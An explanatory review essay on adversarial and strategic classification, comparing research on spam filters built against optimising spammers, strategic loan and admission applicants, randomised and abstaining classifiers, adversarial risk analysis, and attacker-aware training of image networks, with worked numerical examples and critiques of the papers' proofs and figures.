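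Li and colleagues also drew on an experiment by Ke and others, in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Ke's group had fitted a model to the participants' edits, and Li and colleagues retrained a filter against that model. The retrained filter was noticeably better at catching what the participants had sent. The participants were also much less successful than the optimising attacker. This suggests that a defender who assumes attackers always make the best possible response will often overestimate the threat, though ten emails are thin evidence.

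### People who deserve to get through

Strategic classification applies the attacker's value-minus-cost rule to people who want a loan, a job or a university place. In the standard model, the decision-maker publishes a classifier and the applicants respond to it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) attributes this model to 2016 work by Hardt and others.

The comparison with spammers fails because some people who manipulate their features deserve a favourable classification. Every spam message that gets through is an error, so the owner of a spam filter always wants the spammer's edits to fail. A bank wants to reject an applicant who exaggerates his income if he would default, but not if he would repay.

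*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives an example in which this loss can be calculated. A bank's applicants have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and faking a higher score costs γ times the square of the difference, so nobody will fake more than K = 1/√γ points. If K = 1 and the bank accepts everyone who shows a score of 0 or more, all applicants between −1 and 0 fake a passing score, and the bank wrongly accepts a quarter of all applicants.

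Suppose the bank raises the bar to 1. Unqualified applicants would now have to fake more than one point, which isn't worth it, while all qualified applicants can still reach the bar. The bank then makes no mistakes, but half of the qualified applicants, those with true scores between 0 and 1, have to fake a higher score to be accepted. On average, faking takes away a third of the value of acceptance for them. Any of them who can't or won't fake a score is turned away, and Geary and Gouk note that this is a well-known problem with such classifiers.

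Dalvi and colleagues' model of a spam filter built for a strategic attacker assumes that innocent senders never edit their mail, so the filter imposes no editing costs on them. In practice, a shop whose newsletter keeps ending up in the spam folder has the same reason to reword it as a spammer would.

Some changes also make an applicant better qualified, as when a student studies for an exam. Alkarmi and colleagues leave out such changes, so all the effort in their example is wasted. Rewording spam never makes it legitimate mail, so models of evasion don't need to account for real improvement.

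### Choosing the classifier at random

If the defender picks a classifier at random for each message, the attacker has to edit without knowing which one he will face. Suppose a mail provider has two filters that look at different words, and evading each one costs a spammer 4. If he knows which filter is in use, a gain of 5 makes evasion worthwhile. If the provider tosses a coin for each message, evading one filter works only half the time, so it is worthwhile only if the gain is above 8. Evading both always works but costs 8, so it also requires a gain above 8.

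The provider could deter the same spammers by blocking every message that either filter flags. But that would block every legitimate message that either filter wrongly flags, whereas the coin toss blocks only the average of the two filters' false positives. The coin toss has less of an advantage if the same edits work against both filters. If evading both costs 5, it deters only spammers with gains up to 5, and if evading both costs 4, it deters no additional spammers.

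Geary and Gouk point out that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed classifier, since a random rule may put all its probability on one classifier. They also claim that it is strictly better if the best fixed classifier still makes some errors and two equally good fixed classifiers have no best response in common. They argue that the second condition is realistic when features carry overlapping information, because two good classifiers can then rely on different features, as the two spam filters do.

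Their proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that the best response to a classifier is also the one that makes it least accurate. This is true for spammers, but when an applicant who deserves a loan gets one, the bank's classifier becomes more accurate.

Suppose a university can choose between two equally good tests. Every applicant is qualified, but most have to prepare to pass, at a cost of 1.5 per test, and a few can't prepare. Admission is worth 2. If the university announces one test, nearly everyone prepares for it and gets in. If it instead picks the test by coin toss on the day, preparing for one test is worth only 1 on average and preparing for both costs 3, so nobody prepares and the university turns everyone away. Both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold, yet no random rule does better than a fixed test. Randomising discourages everyone from manipulating, so it helps only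 if most of the people it discourages should fail.

For attackers, Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found that the best policy is usually either to randomise evenly or not to randomise at all. They consider two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of items. The defender uses the first with probability p. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts an item to evade one of them. He always succeeds if the defender uses that one, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. His chances are

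attacking the first: 1 − Δ + pΔ

attacking the second: 1 − pΔ

The attacker picks the higher, so the defender does best to make the two equal by setting p = 1/2, even if one classifier is more accurate than the other. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

The improvement is small when both classifiers are good. Two filters that each misclassify 5% of messages can disagree on at most 10%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Two poor filters could disagree more and would resist the attack better, though Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using poor filters to gain this resistance. They saw a related effect when they split the features of the Enron emails between two classifiers. Choosing between the two at random made the defence harder to copy, but the advantage faded with more training data, probably because the classifiers came to agree more often.

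The 95% figure may be too pessimistic because it assumes that a disguise made for one filter gets past the other as often as the two agree on ordinary mail. Two filters can agree on nearly all ordinary mail and still rely on different words, so padding that defeats one may not affect the other. The model also leaves out the manipulation cost, so it can't show the deterrence in the coin-toss example. Deterrence depends on how much higher the manipulation cost is for evading both filters than for evading one, which Δ doesn't measure.

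In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad range of items and can't tailor each one. Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should then usually use the more accurate classifier, unless randomising between classifiers would steer the attacker towards the one that is harder to damage. Suppose the first classifier has a 5% error rate and an attack on it affects 10% of items, while the second has a 3% error rate and an attack on it affects 12%. If the attacker targets whichever classifier best fits the observed verdicts, the defender should use both equally often. If the attacker instead anticipates the damage and chooses accordingly, randomising no longer steers the attack, and the defender should use only the second classifier.

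Vorobeychik and Li treat spam as closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which goes after chosen individuals, as closer to a targeted one. But a spammer who adjusts his wording until it gets past a particular filter fits their targeted model better, no matter how many people he writes to.

### Declining to decide

A classifier can also abstain and leave the decision to a person. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who abstains optimally is never worse off than one who can't abstain. As with randomising, this follows from the definition, because the decision-maker can still choose never to abstain. A badly chosen rule for abstaining can still leave the decision-maker worse off.

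In their example, the bank keeps its bar at 0 but abstains whenever the score an applicant shows is within T of it. An abstention brings the applicant nothing and costs the bank c, compared with 1 for a wrong decision. To be accepted, an applicant must now show a score of at least T. With K = 1, the results are:

| Bank's rule | Who fakes a score | Bank's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | −1 to 0 | 0.25 |
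| Abstain within 0.5 of the bar | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Abstain within 1 of the bar | 0 to 1 | 0.25 × c |

The widest band is best if c is below 0.5, and the middle one is best if c is above 0.5. The widest band stops all unqualified applicants from faking, but every qualified applicant with a true score below 1 has to fake a score. If faking is so easy that K exceeds 4, every applicant can reach any score, and abstaining no longer helps.

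Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and optimise only the abstentions. In this example the bank would do better to raise its cutoff to 1, which reduces its loss to zero and requires the same faking from qualified applicants. Their model also assumes that an applicant gains nothing when the bank abstains. If a careful human review would usually accept qualified applicants, many of them could show their true scores and wait for the review.

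Abstaining is more useful for a spam filter than for the bank. The bank can raise its threshold without causing errors because qualified applicants adjust to it, but most innocent senders don't adjust their mail, so a stricter spam threshold blocks some of it. Holding borderline messages for review deters the spammer just as well, and is better when reviewing them costs less than wrongly blocking the innocent ones among them.

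## Classifiers designed without knowing the attacker's payoff

A mail provider rarely knows what a spammer earns from a delivered message, what an edit costs him, or how likely he thinks the filter is to flag it. Classifiers built for a known attacker assume common knowledge, meaning that attacker and defender know each other's payoffs and beliefs. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) call that assumption unrealistic in security. They put a probability distribution on everything the defender doesn't know about the attacker, and the filter averages over the possibilities.

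### A sample of possible attackers

The 2004 aware classifier adds up the probabilities of all the originals that a spammer would turn into the message that arrived. Adversarial risk analysis keeps this sum but gives each original a weight, which is the probability that he would make that particular change:

P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x → x′) × P(x | spam)

If the defender knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs, every weight would be 1 or 0. The bland message from the earlier example could be a disguise for any of three others. If the spammer is certain to disguise all three this way, the odds of spam are 30. If the chance is 40% for each, the odds are 12, which is still high enough to flag the message when a false positive has a cost of 10. If the chance is 10% for each, the odds are 3, and the message passes.

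The filter works out the weights by simulation:

1. Train an ordinary naive Bayes filter on mail that no attacker has altered.
2. When a message arrives, list what it could have been before editing. If the spammer can add at most one word, the candidates are the message itself and each version with one word removed.
3. For each candidate, draw an attacker at random, with his own gain from delivery, loss from a block, cost per word, attitude to risk and beliefs about which disguises the filter will flag.
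4. Find the edit that this attacker would choose, and repeat with 1,000 attackers. The share who turn the candidate into the message that arrived is its weight.
5. Add up the weighted probabilities and compare the odds with the usual threshold.

The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to specify. His expectations of the filter depend on what he thinks the defender expects of him, which leads to an endless regress. Naveiro and colleagues avoid this by centring his belief on the filter's estimate of the probability that the disguised message is spam. A setting k between 0 and 1 controls how far his belief may differ from that estimate. If the estimate is 50%, k = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 9 percentage points and k = 0.9 gives 27.

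Even a small spread in the attacker's estimates can change the weights a lot. Suppose adding "meeting" leaves a 10% chance of being flagged and adding "agenda" leaves 12%. A spammer who knows this always adds "meeting", so a filter designed for that spammer gives no weight to the possibility that he added "agenda". If his estimate for each word has a standard deviation of five percentage points, he will pick "agenda" about four times in ten.

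### The assumption that the attacker likes risk

The simulated attacker's utility is

exp(ρ(Y − B))

where Y is his gain or loss from the verdict, B is the cost of his edits and ρ is above 0. This function rises more and more steeply as the payoff grows, so he is risk-seeking. Naveiro and colleagues state this as an assumption and offer no evidence for it.

In their experiments, the attacker is risk-seeking (ρ = 0.5). He gains 5 from a delivered message and loses 5 from a blocked one, and each added word lowers his payoff by 0.5. He would value a coin toss between winning 5 and losing 5 as much as a certain gain of 3.6, although its average is zero. A risk-neutral attacker with the same payoffs adds a word whenever it lowers the chance of being blocked by more than 5 percentage points. The risk-seeking attacker adds a word even if it only lowers that chance from 99% to 98.5%. But if the chance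 is already below 22%, he won't add a word even if it guarantees delivery.

A bulk spammer, who should be close to risk-neutral, probably wouldn't do either. The defender's distribution for ρ runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so it excludes him. Extending the range below zero wouldn't cover risk-averse attackers, because the formula would then give an attacker less utility the more he earned. Modeling them requires a minus sign in front of the exponential.

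### Results on spam

The main test used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. Each email has 54 yes/no features for the presence of particular words. The spammer could add at most one word and knew the true chance of being flagged. With k = 0.1 and both kinds of error counted equally, the new filter classified 91.9% of messages correctly, compared with 76.1% for plain naive Bayes. It missed 17.7% of the spam, while naive Bayes missed half.

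It also flagged only 1.9% of innocent messages. The paper gives 68% for the plain filter, which can't be right given that filter's accuracy, but 6.8% would fit. The classifier improves on the plain filter for the same reason the 2004 classifier did, and it has the same weakness against spammers who don't edit their messages. In this simulation, a disguise costs so little that nearly every spammer uses one.

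Naveiro and colleagues then let the attacker add two words and tested the filter on three collections of mail. To save time, they had the filter check only a random half of the possible original messages.

| Collection | Accuracy, plain filter | Accuracy, new filter | Spam missed, plain | Spam missed, new | Innocent mail flagged, plain | Innocent mail flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
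| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% | 28.3% | 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Two words were enough to get every spam message in two of the collections past the plain filter. Its 80% accuracy on Ling-Spam is lower than the 83% that a filter would score by passing every message. The new filter is far better, but blocking even 4% of legitimate messages, let alone 13%, is too high a false positive rate for a mail filter. Raising the penalty for false positives lowers that rate but lets more spam through.

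The defender's guesses in these tests were nearly perfect. The distributions for the gain and the loss had the correct mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, and those for the cost and ρ were also centred on the true values. Another experiment gave the attacker beliefs different from those the defender expected, and compared the new filter with a version that treats his beliefs as known. When his beliefs were close to the expected ones, the two did about equally well if k was small. A large k hurt the new filter because it allowed for more variety than there was. When his beliefs were far off, the version that treated them as known got worse, while the new filter's accuracy stayed above 89%. It stayed above 87% when the errors in his beliefs did not follow the distribution built into the filter.

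These errors were random and scattered around the expected belief. If all spammers underestimated the filter in the same way, the defender's distribution would be centred on the wrong belief. That mistake is more serious, and the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment also keeps the attacker's gains, costs and attitude to risk as the defender expects them.

### Why more insertions are expensive

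The filter runs a separate simulation for every possible original, and each simulated attacker needs a belief about every disguise open to him. For a Spambase message that contains 20 of the 54 words, the work grows like this:

| Words the spammer may add | Possible originals | Beliefs to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 755,000 |
| 2 | 211 | 140 million |
| 3 | 1,351 | 11 billion |

Each extra insertion multiplies the work by roughly a hundred. Examining only a sample of the originals reduces the work but also lowers accuracy. With one insertion allowed, a sample of half of them typically halved the running time and reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. A sample of a tenth reduced accuracy to 84.1% and let through 37% of the spam. The filter flags a message only when the sampled total is clearly above the threshold, and with a small sample fewer spam messages meet that condition.

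Spreading the calculations over 16 processor cores made the filter almost five times faster. Naveiro and colleagues conclude that the method is ready for large problems, but a fivefold speedup doesn't offset the extra computation needed to allow for even one more insertion, and the spammer in the 2004 experiments could make about twenty.

### A list of attacker types

A defender who can't assign a probability distribution to every quantity may still be able to list the possible types of attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) models this as a Bayesian game in which only the attacker knows his type. The defender knows how common each type is and its payoff from each item, but not which type sent a given item.

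The solution extends the random thresholds of Dritsoula and colleagues. For each type i, the defender chooses an allowed gain Kᵢ, which is the highest average payoff that type can get. If a type-i attacker earns Rᵢ(v) when item v passes and loses Lᵢ(v) when the classifier flags it, the classifier must flag v with probability

p(v) = max over i of [Rᵢ(v) − Kᵢ] / [Rᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)]

or never, if this is negative. Any lower probability would let some type earn more than his allowance, and a higher one would only add false alarms.

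Suppose the possible senders are a watch seller with an allowed gain of 4 and a phisher with an allowed gain of 8, and that neither loses anything when blocked. An advertisement worth 12 to the seller and 2 to the phisher has to be flagged 67% of the time to hold the seller's gain to 4. A fake bank notice worth 40 to the phisher and nothing to the seller has to be flagged 80% of the time. If a message is worth 10 to the seller and 16 to the phisher, the seller's limit requires flagging it 60% of the time and the phisher's requires 50%. The classifier uses the higher rate, so it never has to guess who sent the message.

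To set the allowances, the defender minimises

q Σ sᵢ Kᵢ + (1 − q) Σ P(v) c_fa(v) p(v)

where q is the share of items that come from attackers, sᵢ is the share of attackers who are of type i, P(v) is how often innocent users produce v, and c_fa(v) is the cost of a false alarm. Lower allowances reduce the first sum and raise the second. There may be an astronomical number of possible items, but the defender has to find only one number per type. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that a sample of labelled items is enough to do this, without separate estimates of q, sᵢ or P(v).

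They illustrate the method on 284,807 card transactions from September 2013, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The fraudster earns the amount of the transaction if it passes and nothing if the bank blocks it, and a false alarm costs the bank a fixed fraction of the amount. When that fraction is 0.6%, the classifier flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time, which implies an allowed gain of about €70. When it is 7.4%, the classifier flags the same transaction about 10% of the time, and the allowed gain is about €630. This example has only one type of fraudster, so it does not test the method under uncertainty over types. Their simulations with several types use artificial data.

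The defender still needs to know every listed type's payoff for every item, and an attacker who isn't on the list may earn more than any of the allowances. The list could also get very long for spam. The listed attackers create an item from nothing, whereas a spammer's manipulation cost depends on the message he started with, so each starting message would need its own type.

Roussillon and Loiseau also describe a version that learns as items arrive. An attack by type i lowers Kᵢ a little, and an innocent item that the classifier might have flagged raises the allowance that would have caused the flag. The defender has to find out which type made each attack, including the attacks that the classifier missed. A bank may learn this from its customers' complaints, but a mail provider usually won't.

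### Training against what attackers want

Ehrenberg and colleagues require less knowledge of the attacker's payoff. Their defender only rules out some of the errors an attacker might want to cause, then trains against the worst of the remaining possible attackers. This is ordinary worst-case training if the defender rules out no errors, and training without an attacker if the defender rules out all of them.

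Their road-sign experiment shows how much the benefit can depend on details of the training. It used about 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign, divided into round and triangular. The attackers wanted a sign to be mistaken for another of the same shape. The batch size is the number of images the network processes before adjusting its weights.

| Training | Unaltered signs | Same-shape attackers | Worst-case attackers |
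|---|---|---|---|
| Against same-shape attackers, batches of 32 | 92.0% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| Against same-shape attackers, batches of 64 | 87.6% | 57.0% | 54.9% |
| Against worst-case attackers, batches of 64 | 90.9% | 55.4% | 53.9% |

The main results compare the top row with the bottom row, which differ by 9.5 points against same-shape attackers. With equal batch sizes, the difference shrinks to 1.6 points. Ehrenberg and colleagues chose the batch sizes that suited each method and report the middle row in an appendix. Against attackers who wanted a sign mistaken for one of the other shape, the advantage changed less, from 6.1 points with different batch sizes to 5.4 with equal ones.

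The largest gains came on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, when the defender knew the single wrong label that the attacker wanted for each class. One network reached 76.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% after worst-case training. But it classified only 53.9% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack raised its accuracy. This is probably because the attacker always pushes a given class towards the same wrong label, and the network learns to recognise the push. An attacker gains nothing by altering an image when the attack would fail. If he left those images alone, the network's accuracy couldn't exceed 53.9%, and most of its advantage over worst-case training would disappear.

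Knowing what an attacker wants helps little when it rules out few of the possible errors. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 categories, and about 95% of the possible errors cross from one category to another. Training against attackers who want only those errors raised one network's score from 25.6% to 26.2% and lowered another's from 20.5% to 20.2%.

In a setting closer to email filtering, the attacker ranks the possible labels. A spammer, for example, might prefer the main inbox to a promotions folder, and either to the spam folder. On CIFAR-10, training against attackers with such rankings raised accuracy under attack from 58.5% to 61.0% for one network and from 47.1% to 51.0% for another.

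A defender might also use past attacks to learn what attackers want. The wrong labels from attacks on an unprotected network fully revealed the attackers' aims. When the network resisted attack and the attacker had one target per class, the label matched the aim in only 54% of cases, because many attacks failed and produced other labels. Comparing each altered image with its original revealed the aim every time, but a defender seldom has the original.

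### Manipulators who are not rational

These methods all assume that the attacker maximises his own payoff. *Beyond Rational Illusion* drops this assumption for people who change their features to win a favourable decision. It uses three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk.

Loss aversion makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain, 2.25 times as much in the paper's default settings. If this factor applied to the four-edit message, whose minimum evasion cost was 4, the cost would feel like 9. A spammer who gains 6 from evasion would then leave the message unedited, although editing it would give him a net gain of 2.

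People also distort probabilities. At the default setting, a 5% chance of success feels like 11% and an 80% chance feels like 68%, so a person may gamble on an application that is unlikely to succeed, or do more than necessary to secure one that is already likely to succeed.

The third bias concerns the reference point, a person's rough idea of how close to acceptance he already is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's formula, turning a certain rejection into a certain acceptance is worth 2.2 to somebody at 0.8, who experiences a rejection mainly as a loss. It is worth 1 to somebody at 0, so he is more likely to give up.

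A classifier built for rational people can therefore go wrong in either direction. It may raise its bar against changes that nobody makes and reject people who deserve to pass, or it may fail to allow for people who change more than a rational person would. *Beyond Rational Illusion* measures both errors along with accuracy. On its spam data, the accuracy was:

| Classifier built for | Rational manipulators | Biased manipulators | Mixture, 20% rational |
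|---|---|---|---|
| Rational manipulators | 83.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased manipulators | 82.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% |

Across six datasets, allowing for the biases raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points when people had them. When people were rational, it lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, and on three datasets it slightly raised it. The people in this comparison were simulated, with the same kinds of bias that the classifier was designed for. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by ignoring these biases if they exist, but can't establish how common they are.

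The paper also presents the contributions of the biases as more distinct than its results support. It credits the reference point with correcting excessive strictness, but leaving out the reference point raised the rate of wrongful rejections from 5.2% to 6.3%, while leaving out probability distortion raised it to 7.2%. Leaving out any one of the three biases lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

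Loan applicants decide once and have a lot at stake, so such biases are plausible for them. A bulk spammer can try a disguise on a few thousand addresses, count the sales and drop the disguises that don't sell, which should reduce most of his biases without any reasoning. But the volunteers in Ke's experiment showed that people also fail to find the best edits. The sampling method of Naveiro and colleagues could model both the biases and the poor edits, since a simulated attacker can follow a biased or clumsy rule as easily as an optimal one.

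The defender could estimate the biases from examples of features before and after manipulation, but this again requires the originals, and a mail filter receives only the final message.

### A plausible attacker or the worst one

Ehrenberg and colleagues report figures that allow a direct comparison between guessing the attacker's payoff and assuming the worst. In a version of their animal–vehicle experiment with a different type of network, they trained one network against attackers who want confusion between the two groups and another against attackers who want confusion within each group. They then tested each network against attackers who exploit the type of error it had not been trained to resist.

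| Expected attackers | Accuracy if they come | Worst-case training, same attackers | Accuracy if the others come | Worst-case training, same attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 69.8% | 56.8% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Within groups | 50.9% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 56.8% |

For the network in the top row, a correct guess gains 13.0 points and a wrong one loses 22.6. A defender who cares about average accuracy should therefore make that guess only when at least 63% confident that it is correct. The threshold for the other network is 65%, although both the gain and the loss are much smaller.

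This calculation assumes that attackers alter every image. Both networks also did better than the worst-case network on unaltered images, by 12.6 and 4.5 points. If only half of all images are altered, guessing becomes worthwhile at about 30% confidence in either case. Most mail and card payments are innocent or unedited, which favours modelling a plausible attacker over guarding against the worst one.

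A defender's assumptions about attackers may become less likely to hold once the classifier is in use. Attackers who don't fit the assumptions succeed more often, so they have more reason to continue, and other attackers have a reason to imitate them if they can. Whether others will switch depends on what the defender assumed. It is safe to assume that spammers don't want innocent mail blocked, because they would gain nothing by causing that. It is much less safe to assume that they always disguise their messages, because a spammer who learns that a filter relies on this can stop disguising them.

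A defender can protect against such a mistake by giving some weight to attackers other than the one it expects. Ehrenberg and colleagues did this by replacing the expected attacker with a random one in some training rounds. Even with 80% of the rounds replaced, the network kept some of its advantage over worst-case training when the guess was right. When the guess was wrong, the replacements reduced the loss, but the network never matched worst-case training against the least favourable attacker.

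This insurance can have only a small downside for a spam filter. Suppose the plain filter puts the odds that a message is spam at 1,000 to 1, and the defender assumes that 5% of spammers never edit their messages. Even if the filter is certain that the other spammers would have disguised this message, the odds stay at 50 to 1 or higher, so it still flags the message when a false positive has a penalty of 10. But it also blocks some innocent messages that look equally suspicious.

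How much everyday accuracy to give up for protection against the worst case depends on how much harm a mistake about the attacker would do. If spammers find a gap in a mail filter, users report the messages and the provider can retrain within days. A bank that misjudges a fraudster may lose the money before it learns that its model was wrong, so it has more reason to accept the lower accuracy.
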